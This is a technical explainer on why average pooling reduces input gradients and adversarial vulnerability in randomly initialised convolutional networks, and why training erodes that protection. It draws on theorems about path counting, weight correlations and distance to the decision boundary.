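# Why the adversarial robustness that pooling gives untrained convolutional networks shrinks after training

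## Pooling, random initialisation and how robustness is measured

A convolutional neural network is a program used mostly to classify images. It passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which scans for small local patterns. Such networks can give wrong answers after changes too slight for a person to notice. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the pixel values of a photograph by about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, and GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, changed its answer. An adversarial perturbation is a small input change chosen by an attacker to make a classifier give a different answer. A network is robust to the extent that small changes to its input cannot change its answer.

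Most convolutional networks shrink the image as it moves through the layers, and average pooling does so by replacing each small window of values with its mean. Averaging dilutes a change to any single value, so it ought to make a network harder to fool. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) proved a version of this for networks whose weights are still random. They showed that average pooling shrinks the input gradient (the vector of derivatives of the network's output or loss with respect to each input value) by a factor that depends on the window sizes. When they trained such networks, the trained networks were harder to fool than ones that shrink the image in other ways, but easier to fool than the theorem had suggested, and their gradients were about ten times larger than predicted. The paper did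 not explain why training removes part of a protection that seemed built into the architecture.

### Layers, and three ways to shrink a feature map

A colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, small blocks of weights. To compute one output value, the layer lays a filter over a patch of the input, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it and adds up the products. Then it slides the same filter to the next position. The outputs of one filter form a new grid, called a feature map. A layer with 64 filters produces 64 feature maps, which are the channels of the next layer's input. Dumoulin and Visin (2016) explain in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* that a convolution differs from a general linear layer because each output depends on only a few inputs and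 every position reuses the same weights. A filter 3 values wide and 3 high that spans 64 channels has 576 weights, whatever the size of the image.

A nonlinear function follows each convolution, usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Many networks put batch normalisation between the two. This layer subtracts a channel's mean, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies by one learned number and adds another. It became popular because it speeds up training. *Batch Normalization* (2015), which introduced it, matched the best existing classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in 7% of the training steps. During training, the mean and standard deviation come from the current batch of examples. Afterwards, as *Recurrent Batch Normalization* (2016) describes, they typically come from the whole training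 set, so batch normalisation amounts to one fixed multiplication and one fixed shift per channel. Only the multiplier affects the layer's derivatives, and it is large where the channel's standard deviation is small.

A 2 by 2 window of a feature map might have 2 and 8 in the top row and 5 and 1 in the bottom row. There are three common ways to reduce it to one number.

A strided convolution skips positions. Dumoulin and Visin point out that moving the filter two steps at a time gives the same result as applying it everywhere and keeping every second output. *Universal Pooling* (2019) accordingly writes striding as a rule that keeps the top-left value of each window. If the top-left value is 2 and the others are 8, 5 and 1, striding keeps 2, max pooling keeps the largest value, 8, and average pooling gives (2 + 8 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 4.

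| Operation | Output | Derivative with respect to 2, 8, 5 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Strided convolution | 2 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Max pooling | 8 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Average pooling | 4 | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ |

Striding and max pooling each pass on one of the four values at full strength and block the rest, although max pooling would pass on the 5 instead if it increased enough. Average pooling passes on all four at quarter strength. The pooling window size, a, is the number of values averaged into one, so here a = 4.

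### Random weights and their scale

Training starts from random weights, and their scale matters because layers multiply. If every layer rescales its signal by a factor β, then L layers rescale it by β to the power L, which soon becomes enormous or vanishingly small. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, worked out which scale avoids this in a ReLU network. Each output is a sum of n products, where n is the number of inputs the filter covers. If the weights are independent with mean zero, the variance of that sum is n times the variance of a weight times the mean square of an input. The inputs have themselves just passed through a ReLU, which zeroes the negative half of a symmetric distribution and so halves its mean square. From one layer to the next the variance therefore changes by the factor

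½ · n · Var(w),

and it stays constant if Var(w) = 2/n. This rule is He initialisation. For the filter with 576 inputs it gives a standard deviation of about 0.059. The same argument run backwards, from output to input, yields almost the same condition for the gradients.

In deep networks, a small error in the scale of the initial weights can prevent training. Kaiming He and colleagues calculated that in one network with ten convolutional layers, a standard deviation of 0.01 everywhere would shrink the gradient between the tenth layer and the second about 17,000-fold compared with their rule, which sets the variance to 2/n. They also trained a 30-layer network using their rule, but the same network stalled completely when it started from variance 1/n, an older rule derived for layers without ReLU. Both rules worked with 22 layers. The older rule makes the weights' standard deviation smaller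 by a factor of √2 in each layer, which compounds to roughly 33,000 over 30 layers.

A designer can't get small gradients just by starting with small weights because, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note, the output signal would vanish too. Average pooling is an exception to the rule. Its weights are fixed at 1/a, where a is the number of inputs, whereas random weights would typically be closer to 1/√a in size. The 2019 theorem depends on this difference.

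### What a small perturbation can do to the loss

A perturbation δ has one entry for each input value, and there are several ways to measure its size. The l1 norm adds up the absolute values of the entries. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute entry. Shifting four pixel values by 0.1 each gives an l1 norm of 0.4, an l2 norm of 0.2 and an l-infinity norm of 0.1.

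Training minimises a loss, which for classifiers is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right class. Let g be the gradient of this loss with respect to the input. A small perturbation δ changes the loss by approximately g·δ, the sum of the products of matching entries. An attacker who can change the input by at most ε wants to make this sum as large as possible.

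Under an l-infinity limit every entry may move by ε, so the best choice moves each one in the direction of the sign of its derivative, and the loss rises by ε times the l1 norm of g. This is the "fast gradient sign method" of Goodfellow and colleagues. Under an l2 limit the best perturbation points along g, and the loss rises by ε times the l2 norm of g. An l1 limit favours spending everything on the single most sensitive value, for a rise of ε times the l-infinity norm. In general

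greatest loss increase ≈ ε · ‖g‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

for an attack limited in the l_p norm. The l_q norm is called the dual of the l_p norm. With g = (3, −4) and ε = 0.1, the three attacks gain 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4. The loss increase estimated in this way is the network's first-order vulnerability.

The formula is exact only for infinitesimal changes, so it needs checking on real networks. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained several networks of one architecture on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, using various methods to keep gradients small. Whichever method was used, the average gradient norm almost determined how often an attack of 0.5% of the pixel range succeeded. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) similarly reports that the l1 norm of the loss gradient is about a hundred times smaller in robust models than in non-robust ones of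 the same architecture. However, the formula underestimates the damage. On CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 256 by 256 pixels, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradients at the original images were on average only half as large as those in their surroundings. First-order vulnerability therefore seems better at predicting which network is weaker than at predicting the exact damage.

Comparing images of different sizes takes one more adjustment. Write d for the input dimension, the number of input values. If each value may move by the same amount ε∞, the l2 norm of the whole perturbation grows like √d and its l1 norm like d, so the limit for an l_p attack has to be

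ε_p = ε∞ · d^(1/p).

A shift of 1/255 in every value has an l2 norm of 0.22 in a 32 by 32 colour image, where d is 3,072, and 1.5 in a 224 by 224 colour image, where d is 150,528. Keeping the limit at 0.22 for the larger image would allow only a seventh as much change per value.

Many tiny changes to an input can add up to a large change in a network's output. For a linear score with n weights of average size m, Goodfellow and colleagues calculated that changing each input by ε can shift the score by ε·m·n, and concluded that the effect can grow in proportion to the dimension n. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected this by pointing out that weights initialised in the usual way have size about 1/√n, so the shift grows only as √n.

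The choice of norm also matters for pooling. In the 2 by 2 window, under an l2 limit of 0.1, an attacker can move the strided output by 0.1 but the averaged output by only 0.05. Under an l-infinity limit of 0.1, both outputs can move by 0.1, since all four values can shift together. This equality is specific to a single window, where striding ignores three of the four values. In a whole random network, convolutions make each output depend on many pixels with mixed signs, and the l1 and l2 norms of the gradient then rise and fall in proportion. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found nearly the same proportionality in their trained CIFAR-10 networks.

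### Gradient norm, distance, accuracy under attack and noise

A small gradient is not the same thing as a distant decision boundary, the surface on which two classes tie. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, define robustness at an image as the l2 norm of the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class, which is the distance to that boundary. For a linear classifier f(x) = w·x + b, whose answer is the sign of f, the gradient of the output is w everywhere and

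distance = |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂.

For attacks measured in another norm, the dual norm of w replaces the l2 norm (Zhao, 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*).

At the point (1, 1), the function f = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 has an output of 2 and a gradient norm of 5, so the point is 0.4 from the decision boundary. Multiplying f by ten raises the output to 20 and the gradient norm to 50, but changes neither the distance nor any of the classifier's decisions. The gradient of the loss shrinks instead. If the point belongs to the positive class and the loss is the two-class cross-entropy, the l2 norm of that gradient falls from 0.6 to about 0.0000001, because the classifier is now so confident that its loss is almost zero. The same decision rule can therefore have a gradient ten times larger or millions of times smaller, depending on whether one measures the gradient of the output or of the loss.

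Simon-Gabriel and colleagues remark that in deep networks, too, rescaling all the weights by a constant leaves the decisions unchanged but alters the cross-entropy, and therefore how much an attack raises the loss. A theorem about gradients at initialisation therefore doesn't establish how far inputs are from the decision boundary. A layer that shrinks every gradient might shrink the differences between the class outputs just as much, in which case that distance would stay the same.

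No simple formula gives the distance for a deep network. The DeepFool algorithm approximates it by treating the network as linear around the current point, stepping to the boundary of that linear version, and repeating until the class changes. Because the perturbation it finds changes the class, its length is an upper bound on the true distance. A weaker search gives a looser bound. For GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found perturbations with an average length of 0.19% of the image's l2 norm. The fast gradient sign method needed 4.7%, with a step just large enough to fool the network on 90% of images.

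Most papers on defences report accuracy under a named attack, meaning the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after an attacker has perturbed each one within a fixed limit. The usual choice is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps up the loss gradient and after each step pulls the perturbation back inside the limit. Here too, a failed attack is weak evidence that a network is robust. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) re-tested more than 50 models from published defence papers with a combination of four attacks. For 13 of them, accuracy under attack dropped by more than 10% from the published figure. Croce and Hein traced one of the failures to the same rescaling problem. A CIFAR-10 model had such large outputs that its loss gradient was zero in nearly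 every coordinate, which left PGD without a direction to follow. Dividing the outputs by a constant gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness without changing any of the model's classifications.

Random noise is a far milder test than an adversarial attack, since its effects on the output mostly cancel. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that for a linear classifier, or one whose boundary is nearly flat, noise in a random direction must be on the order of √d times the distance to the boundary before it changes the answer, where d is the number of input dimensions. For a small colour image, √d is about 55. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) proves that averaging k values divides the variance of independent Gaussian noise by k, so average pooling over a 2 by 2 window halves the noise's standard deviation. But an attacker has no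 reason to keep the changes independent. Goodfellow and colleagues tested how far resistance to noise carries over to adversarial images, using handwritten digits. An ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial images. Training with random shifts of the same size at every pixel only reduced the error to 86.2%. Adversarial training, which uses images perturbed by attacking the network as it trains, reduced it to 17.9%.

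## What average pooling does to the input gradient before training

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derive that vulnerability grows with image size and that average pooling counteracts this growth. Both results come from calculating how strongly a logit depends on a single input value. A logit is the raw score that a network gives to a class before it turns the scores into probabilities. With random weights, the derivative of a logit is as likely to be negative as positive, so its average is zero whatever its typical size. They therefore calculate the average of its square.

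### Five assumptions about a random network

The paper labels its assumptions H1 to H5. A neuron here is a single computed value, such as one position in one feature map.

- H1: A ReLU follows every neuron except the inputs, and it blocks half of the signals that reach it, independently of the weights.
- H2: The neurons form layers, and no path through the network crosses the same layer twice.
- H3: Every weight has mean zero and variance 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to its neuron.
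- H4: Weights in different layers are independent.
- H5: Two different weights in the same layer are uncorrelated.

H2 describes an ordinary layered network, and He initialisation satisfies H3, H4 and H5 by construction. H1 is less obvious, because a ReLU opens when the weighted sum of its neuron's inputs is positive, which depends on the weights. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues nevertheless call H1 a very good approximation at initialisation.

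In fully connected networks, every neuron receives every value of the previous layer. For these networks, *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks* (Hanin and Nica, 2018) proves that the ReLUs affect the size of the derivatives as if independent coin flips decided which were open. The proof first shows that each ReLU is open with probability one half, whatever its input, because reversing the sign of all the weights entering a neuron gives an equally likely draw and turns an open ReLU into a closed one. *Which Neural Net Architectures Give Rise to Exploding and Vanishing Gradients?* (Hanin, 2018) reaches the same average squared derivative for these networks as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, without assuming H1.

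Both proofs require independent weights, and Hanin warns that the results do not carry over directly to convolutional networks, where many neurons share one filter. Average pooling makes this limitation a little more important. Neighbouring neurons in a feature map apply the same filter to overlapping patches, so their ReLUs tend to be active together, and pooling averages these neighbours. H1 is therefore still an approximation for convolutional networks with pooling.

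### Counting paths from a pixel to a class score

Suppose an input value x feeds two hidden neurons with weights 0.5 and −0.3, and these feed a logit with weights 0.4 and 0.2. The input reaches the logit along two paths. Multiplying the weights along each path gives 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and −0.3 × 0.2 = −0.06. If both ReLUs are open, the derivative of the logit is the sum of the two products, 0.14. If the second ReLU is closed, only the first path counts and the derivative is 0.2. The chain rule gives the same recipe for a ReLU network of any size:

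∂f/∂x = sum, over all open paths from x to the logit f, of the product of the weights along the path.

Squaring this sum produces one square for every path and one cross-term for every pair of different paths. The cross-terms average to zero. Two different paths, traced back from the logit, separate at some neuron, where they pass through two different weights. These two weights have mean zero and are uncorrelated. They are also independent of the other weights on the two paths, which lie in other layers, so the average of the product contains a factor of zero. The argument also holds for convolutional filters, which reuse the same weights at every position, because two paths that separate at a neuron use different entries of its filter.

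Only the squared terms remain. For a step into a neuron with n inputs, the squared weight averages 2/n and the ReLU is open with probability ½, so the step contributes a factor of 1/n. In a fully connected network with 3,072 inputs and hidden layers of 500 and 100 neurons, each input has 500 × 100 paths to a given logit, and the square of each path's product averages 1/(3,072 × 500 × 100). Multiplying these cancels the hidden-layer widths, so the average squared derivative is 1/3,072. Hanin's theorem gives the same value, one divided by the input dimension, for every choice of depth and width.

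Simon-Gabriel and colleagues extend the cancellation to other layered architectures with a random walk. The walk starts at the logit, steps back to one of the neurons that feed it, choosing each with equal probability, and continues until it reaches an input. At a neuron with n inputs each choice has probability 1/n. The probability of walking a particular path therefore equals the average square of that path's product. Since every walk ends at some input, the probabilities add up to 1, and so do the average squared derivatives:

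E ‖∂f/∂x‖₂² = 1.

The result does not depend on depth, width, filter size or image size. (Real networks have no ReLU after the logits, which under H3 changes the 1 to a 2 but affects nothing else.) It does not depend on striding either. A strided convolution discards neurons and all the paths through them, but the remaining neurons have as many inputs as before and the walk still ends somewhere.

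If all d inputs are equally likely end points, each gradient coordinate has an average square of 1/d and a typical size of 1/√d. The paper states this condition as a symmetry in which the paths from every input to the logit pass through the same collection of in-degrees (a neuron's in-degree is its number of inputs). Fully connected networks satisfy it exactly. Convolutional networks satisfy it except near the image border, where fewer filter positions cover each pixel. Striding can also break the symmetry, even when the layer's size is a multiple of the stride, a case that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues count as exactly symmetric. For example, a 3 by 3 filter that moves two steps at a time covers some pixels four times and others only once. *Achieving robustness in classification using optimal transport with hinge regularization* (2020) lists this uneven coverage as the main drawback of striding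 in its own calculations. The l2 result does not need the symmetry, and for one such layer the uneven coverage lowers the l1 norm by only about 3%.

First-order vulnerability follows directly. With d coordinates of size 1/√d, the l_q norm of the gradient is about d^(1/q) · d^(−1/2). Multiplying this by the attack limit ε_p = ε∞ · d^(1/p), with 1/p + 1/q = 1, gives

ε_p · ‖∂f/∂x‖_q ≈ ε∞ · √d

for every choice of p. The gradient of the loss is a combination of the logit gradients, weighted by the network's class probabilities, and it scales in the same way. Going from 32 by 32 to 224 by 224 colour images multiplies d by 49 and the predicted vulnerability by 7. To stop the growth, a designer would have to bring the coordinates down to size 1/d, whereas standard initialisation holds them at 1/√d.

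### The average-pooling theorem

Average pooling falls outside the argument so far because its weights are fixed. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues cover it with a separate theorem. A network may contain convolutional layers, fully connected layers and n average-pooling layers in any order, as long as each pooling layer has non-overlapping windows. The pooling weights are exempt from H3, and no ReLU follows a pooling layer. If the windows contain a₁, …, aₙ values, then

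‖∂f/∂x‖₂ ∝ 1/√(a₁ · a₂ · … · aₙ),

and each coordinate is proportional to 1/√(d · a₁ · a₂ · … · aₙ).

The random walk explains the square root. At a 2 by 2 pooling neuron, the walk moves to each of the four inputs with probability ¼. In an ordinary neuron with four inputs, the average squared weight, halved for the ReLU, would also be ¼, and the four contributions would add up to 1. Each pooling weight is itself ¼, so its square is 1/16 and the four contributions add up to ¼. For a pooling window with *a* inputs, the squared gradient therefore falls by a factor of *a*, and the gradient by √*a*.

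The cross-terms also need a new argument, because two paths traced back from the logit may now separate at a pooling neuron, where both weights are 1/a and their product does not average to zero. The proof therefore traces paths forwards from the input. A pooling layer with non-overlapping windows sends each value to exactly one output, so it can merge two paths but never separate them. Paths that start at the same input must therefore separate at a convolutional or fully connected layer, where they use two different random weights, and the cross-term averages to zero as before. This step would fail with overlapping windows, because one value would enter several averages.

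The paper's 2018 version, *Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks Increases with Input Dimension*, stated that average pooling over n neurons divides all gradients by n, but the proof in its appendix gives √n. The later theorem also uses √n.

Max pooling has no theorem of this kind. It passes on only its largest input, and which input is largest depends on the weights, so the average over weights can no longer be separated from the average over open paths.

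### Pooling down to a single pixel

If a network pools until each feature map is a single value, the product of the window sizes equals the number of pixels, which Simon-Gabriel and colleagues equate with d. The gradient coordinates then shrink like 1/d instead of 1/√d, and vulnerability stops growing with image size. The researchers conclude that such a network would be "completely robust to adversarial examples".

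That goes further than the theorem. Colour images have three values per pixel, so if the gradient's coordinates are of typical size, its l1 norm is √(d / number of pixels) = √3, or about 1.7, at every resolution. An attacker who shifts each value by 1/255 can then move a logit by roughly 0.007 in both a 32 by 32 image and a 224 by 224 image. Without average pooling, the figures would be 0.22 and 1.5. Pooling makes vulnerability much smaller and independent of resolution, but not zero, and a perturbation ten times as large still has ten times the effect. Whether 0.007 is enough to change the predicted class depends on the gap between the logits, which pooling may also reduce. The 2018 version made the more careful claim that vulnerability to l-infinity attacks becomes independent of resolution, provided that the assumptions still hold after training.

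### An eightfold advantage for one CIFAR-10 network

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the theorem on CIFAR-10 with a network of six convolutional layers of 64 channels each. A layer that shrinks the feature map follows every second convolution, and a final average pooling reduces each channel to one value. They trained versions in which the shrinking layers used average pooling, striding or max pooling. The paper does not calculate how much the theorem predicts these versions will differ, but this can be calculated from the layout, assuming that the convolutions preserve the size of the map.

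Three 2 by 2 poolings shrink the map from 32 by 32 to 4 by 4, and the final average covers the remaining 16 values. The product of the window sizes is 4 × 4 × 4 × 16 = 1,024, so the average-pooling version should have gradients √1,024 = 32 times smaller than a network with no averaging. The strided version also ends with the 4 by 4 average, which makes its gradients √16 = 4 times smaller. Average pooling therefore has a predicted advantage over striding of 32 / 4 = 8. This factor applies to attacks in any of the norms because, by the theorem, averaging shrinks every coordinate of the gradient equally.

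The factor of eight is a ratio of averages over many random draws of the weights, and individual networks vary around those averages. Hanin and Nica calculated that in a fully connected ReLU network, the squared length of a small change after it passes through the layers approximately follows a log-normal distribution, whose spread depends on the sum of the reciprocals of the layer widths. For six layers of 64 neurons with Gaussian weights, their formula gives a typical deviation in length of about 40% up or down, and a tenfold deviation would be seven standard deviations out. Convolutional networks with 64 channels need not follow the formula exactly, but chance in the initial draw is not a plausible explanation for gradients ten times larger than predicted, especially across the 20 networks of each kind trained for the paper.

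### The part of the damping that training cannot remove

The theorem needs random weights. What happens inside a pooling layer does not depend on them, and a short calculation gives it exactly.

Let y be the average of a values, and let g be the derivative of the loss with respect to y. Each of the a values receives the derivative g/a. Their squares add up to a · (g/a)² = g²/a. If the windows do not overlap, summing over all windows gives

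‖gradient below the pooling layer‖₂ = (1/√a) · ‖gradient above it‖₂.

This is an equality for every input, every set of weights and every loss function, before, during and after training. The effect on other norms is different:

| Operation | l1 norm of the gradient | l2 norm | l-infinity norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strided selection | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Max pooling | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
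| Average pooling | unchanged | divided by √a | divided by a |

The same numbers appear in work on Lipschitz constants. A layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. *Discrete Deep Feature Extraction* (2016) derives a constant of 1 for keeping every S-th value and for taking the maximum of S values. For averaging, it derives √S times the largest weight, which is 1/√S when the weights are equal. *Lipschitz constant estimation for 1D convolutional neural networks* (2022) also proves 1/√ℓ for an average over ℓ values. The guarantee is weaker for overlapping windows. The bound in *Achieving robustness in classification using optimal transport with hinge regularization* is ⅓ for separate 3 by 3 windows but ⅔ when the windows move two steps at a time.

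The Lipschitz constant of average pooling gives only an upper bound on how large a change in the input can be after pooling. If each window contains a values, a change that is uniform within each window shrinks in Euclidean norm by a factor of exactly √a, while a checkerboard pattern of equal increases and decreases averages to zero in 2 by 2 windows. Gradients passing backwards through the pooling layer always shrink by a factor of exactly √a.

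In the CIFAR-10 network with average pooling, the four averaging layers multiply the l2 norm of the gradient by ½, ½, ½ and ¼, and training does not change these factors. If a trained network has larger gradients than the theorem predicts, the excess must come from the other layers or the loss.

The loss cannot contribute much. For the cross-entropy, the l2 norm of the gradient with respect to the logits is

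√((1 − q_c)² + sum of q_k² over the wrong classes k),

where q_c is the probability that the network gives to the right class and q_k the probability of class k. An untrained network that gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1 has a norm of 0.95. The maximum is √2, or 1.41, when the network puts all its confidence in one wrong class. Of a tenfold increase in the loss gradient, the loss function can therefore account for a factor of 1.5 at most, and the convolutions, ReLUs, normalisation layers and final linear layer must supply a factor of at least 6.7. No single layer has to change dramatically for this. Six convolutional blocks that each amplified the gradient by 47% more than at initialisation would together produce a factor of ten.

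Average pooling leaves the gradient's l1 norm, on which l-infinity attacks depend, unchanged. Pooling weakens these attacks in a random network only because the convolutions below it mix the evenly spread derivatives with random signs. That part of the protection depends on weights that training can change.

### Which assumptions survive training

Training leaves H2 alone, since it does not rewire the network. It can break the other four.

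H1 fails if ReLUs stop being open half of the time. If they were open 70% of the time in each of six layers, the gradient would be 2.7 times larger. H1 also fails because a trained ReLU is no longer independent of its neuron's weights, since it opens for the patterns those weights have come to match. H3 fails as soon as the weights grow or their average moves away from zero. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest enforcing both assumptions, if necessary, with batch normalisation or with penalties on the average and variance of each layer's weights.

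They see no such remedy for H4 and H5, and call it "absurd" to expect all the weights to stay uncorrelated. The first training step already breaks H4 because, by the chain rule, the update to a weight is the signal from below multiplied by the derivative from above, and both depend on the weights of other layers. H5 fails because all the weights of a filter are trained on the same images, in which neighbouring pixels are usually similar.

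Small correlations between paths can have large effects because there are so many cross-terms. If the CIFAR-10 network uses unstrided convolutions with 3 by 3 filters, each input value has about 4 × 10^16 paths to each logit. For N paths with equal variances and average correlation ρ, the expected squared derivative grows by a factor of 1 + (N − 1)ρ. An average correlation of 3 × 10^(−15) would be enough to make the gradient ten times larger.

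Correlations can also cancel the specific advantage of pooling. The derivative of a pooled value with respect to a pixel is the average of the derivatives of the a neurons in its window. Averaging makes independent quantities smaller by √a, but has no effect on quantities that are all equal. If the derivatives have a correlation of ρ with each other, the reduction is

√((1 + (a − 1)ρ) / a).

For a 2 by 2 window, this is 0.5 when ρ is 0, about 0.79 when ρ is 0.5, and 1 when ρ is 1. With a correlation of 0.5 at each of the three poolings, the predicted eightfold advantage over striding would shrink to about twofold. Filters that become smooth during training would raise ρ. The formula is consistent with the exact factor of 1/√a, because the pooling layer still shrinks the gradient by √a and the layers below it then amplify the result more than random layers would. Correlation affects strided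 networks less, since they keep only one neuron per window and do no averaging. This fits the suspicion of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues that networks with average pooling violate the assumptions more than strided ones, though they did not measure the correlations.

The theorem also leaves out batch normalisation, which follows every convolution in Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks and rescales the gradient by factors that the path count omits. This can matter even before training. Schoenholz and colleagues (2019), in *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization*, showed that in wide, fully connected networks batch normalisation makes gradients grow exponentially with depth at initialisation, and that changing the weight variance or the nonlinear function does not prevent it. After a single training step the gradients varied far less in size. The CIFAR-10 networks have only six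 layers, however, which limits such growth, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues report that the trained gradients exceeded both the prediction and the networks' own initial gradients by an order of magnitude. The prediction must therefore have been roughly right before training, despite the normalisation layers.

Batch normalisation can also offset pooling's reduction of the gradient. If the four values in each window varied independently, averaging them would halve the channel's spread, and so halve the spread of the next convolution's outputs. Batch normalisation would divide by this smaller spread, which would double the gradient on the backward pass and cancel the factor of ½ from the pooling layer. If the four values were nearly equal, their average would vary as much as each of them, and the factor of ½ would remain. Real feature maps fall between these two cases, depending on the filters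 and on how similar neighbouring pixels are in the images.

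## What is proved about the decision boundary of untrained networks

An untrained network has not learned to classify correctly, so its robustness can't be measured by how much accuracy it loses. In theorems about random networks, the predicted class is therefore usually the sign of a single output f, and robustness is the distance an input must move to change that sign. Where the network is nearly linear, this distance is roughly |f| / ‖∇f‖₂. Average pooling shrinks the input gradient ∇f, but the distance grows only if f shrinks by a smaller factor.

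### Four pixels, with and without pooling

A toy calculation, not taken from the papers discussed here, shows that the answer depends on the image. It uses four pixel values of typical size s, measured from zero. One classifier keeps a single pixel, as striding does, and computes f = w · x₁. Another averages all four and computes f = w · (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)/4.

| Classifier and image | Typical output | l2 norm of the gradient | l2 distance to the boundary |
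|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel kept | s·\|w\| | \|w\| | s |
| Mean of four independent pixels | s·\|w\| / 2 | \|w\| / 2 | s |
| Mean of four equal pixels | s·\|w\| | \|w\| / 2 | 2s |

When four independent pixels with mean zero and typical size s are averaged, they partly cancel, and their mean has a typical size of s/2. The output and gradient both halve, so the distance to the decision boundary doesn't change. In a smooth patch, where all four pixels are equal, averaging halves the gradient but doesn't change the output. The attacker must cancel four pixels instead of one, which takes a perturbation of length 2s instead of s.

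Most windows fall in between. Let ρ be the average product of two pixels in the window divided by their mean square, so that a shared non-zero mean counts as similarity. Pooling a values then multiplies the typical distance by

√(1 + (a − 1)ρ).

For a 2 by 2 window, this is 1 when ρ is 0, 1.58 when ρ is 0.5 and 2 when ρ is 1. Under an l-infinity limit, a single window does not increase the distance, which is s for both the smooth patch and the single pixel, and only s/2 for the independent pixels. The gradient theorem for average pooling averages over the weights, so its result, unlike these values, is the same for every input.

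### A guaranteed distance for very wide networks

De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*, proved a lower bound on the distance from an image to the decision boundary. Their theorem covers networks that combine convolutions, ReLUs, fully connected layers, skip connections and pooling, in the limit where every hidden layer has infinitely many channels. In this limit, the network's output f(x) for an image x is a sum of many small random terms, and the outputs for any set of images jointly follow a Gaussian distribution. Such a random function is called a Gaussian process. If its mean is zero, it is completely described by its kernel K(x, y), the average of f(x)·f(y) over all draws of the weights.

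The theorem needs two conditions on the kernel, with positive constants C and M:

√K(x, x) ≥ C · ‖x‖₂

√(average of (f(x) − f(y))²) ≤ M · C · ‖x − y‖₂

The first condition means that the typical output is not too small relative to the size of the image. The second means that two nearby images typically get similar outputs. The kernel also determines the left-hand side of the second condition, because the average squared difference between the outputs is K(x, x) − 2K(x, y) + K(y, y).

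The proof compares two quantities. The output at a given image has a Gaussian distribution whose width is at least C‖x‖₂, so it rarely lands very close to zero. De Palma and colleagues then bound the largest change in f that any perturbation of l1 norm r can cause. This comes to M·C·r times some logarithmic factors. A boundary can lie within r only if the output is smaller than that largest change, and the probability of this is at most about M·r / ‖x‖₂, again up to logarithms. With probability at least 1 − δ, the l1 distance to the boundary is therefore at least of order

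δ · ‖x‖₂ / M.

If the pixel values are about 1 in size, then ‖x‖₂ is about √d, where d is the input dimension (n in the paper). The image's l1 norm is about d, so the guaranteed l1 distance is a fraction of order 1/√d of that norm. The same fraction holds in every l_p norm, because an l1 guarantee converts directly into the others. For a small colour image, 1/√d is 1.8%.

An attacker who must choose a direction before the weights are drawn does much worse. By the theorem, such an attacker can move the image by a fraction of its length that does not depend on the resolution and will probably not reach a decision boundary. With M = 1, the probability of reaching one within 6% of the image's length is at most 10%.

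The result is useful for showing how the distance scales but not for estimating its actual size. With d = 3,072, pixel values of size 1, M = 1 and δ = 10%, the full formula gives a guaranteed l1 distance of 0.04, for an image whose values add up to 3,072. De Palma and colleagues say that the constants are not sharp.

### Why the guarantee weakens when a network pools

Pooling enters the guarantee through M:

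M = √(number of input pixels / number of pixels before flattening).

Flattening lines up the network's remaining values and passes them to a fully connected layer. In this model only pooling reduces the number of pixels, so M is 1 without pooling, and each pooling layer multiplies it by √a. A network that reduces a 32 by 32 image to 4 by 4 has M = √(1,024 / 16) = 8, and its guaranteed distance is one eighth that of a network without pooling. If the network pools down to a single pixel, M is 32 for this image and 224 for a 224 by 224 image, and the guaranteed distance falls from order 1/√d of the image to order 1/d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues called these single-pixel networks completely robust.

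The two theorems are compatible, because De Palma and colleagues proved a lower bound on the distance to the boundary, and a weaker lower bound does not mean that the boundary is closer.

They also use sum pooling, which adds up the values in a window without dividing by their number. A sum is a times the average, so sum pooling multiplies the gradient by √a where average pooling divides it by √a. The output is also a times larger than with average pooling, so the boundary does not move. The next layer's weights can absorb this factor, and the bound holds for any choice of weight variances, so the guarantee also covers average pooling. Because of sum pooling, the gradients in the two papers are not comparable, but M would grow with either kind of pooling.

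M grows because the proof allows for a perturbation that is uniform within each window and, at the same time, an image that is as irregular as possible. When a layer adds up *a* changes, the square of the sum can be as much as *a* times the sum of the squares, which happens when all the changes are equal. For the output, De Palma and colleagues use only the fact that neighbouring values have non-negative average products, which follows from the ReLU in the previous layer. The mean square of the sum is then at least the sum of the mean squares, with equality when the values are uncorrelated. For a smooth image, the output would grow as fast as the change, and M would not need to grow.

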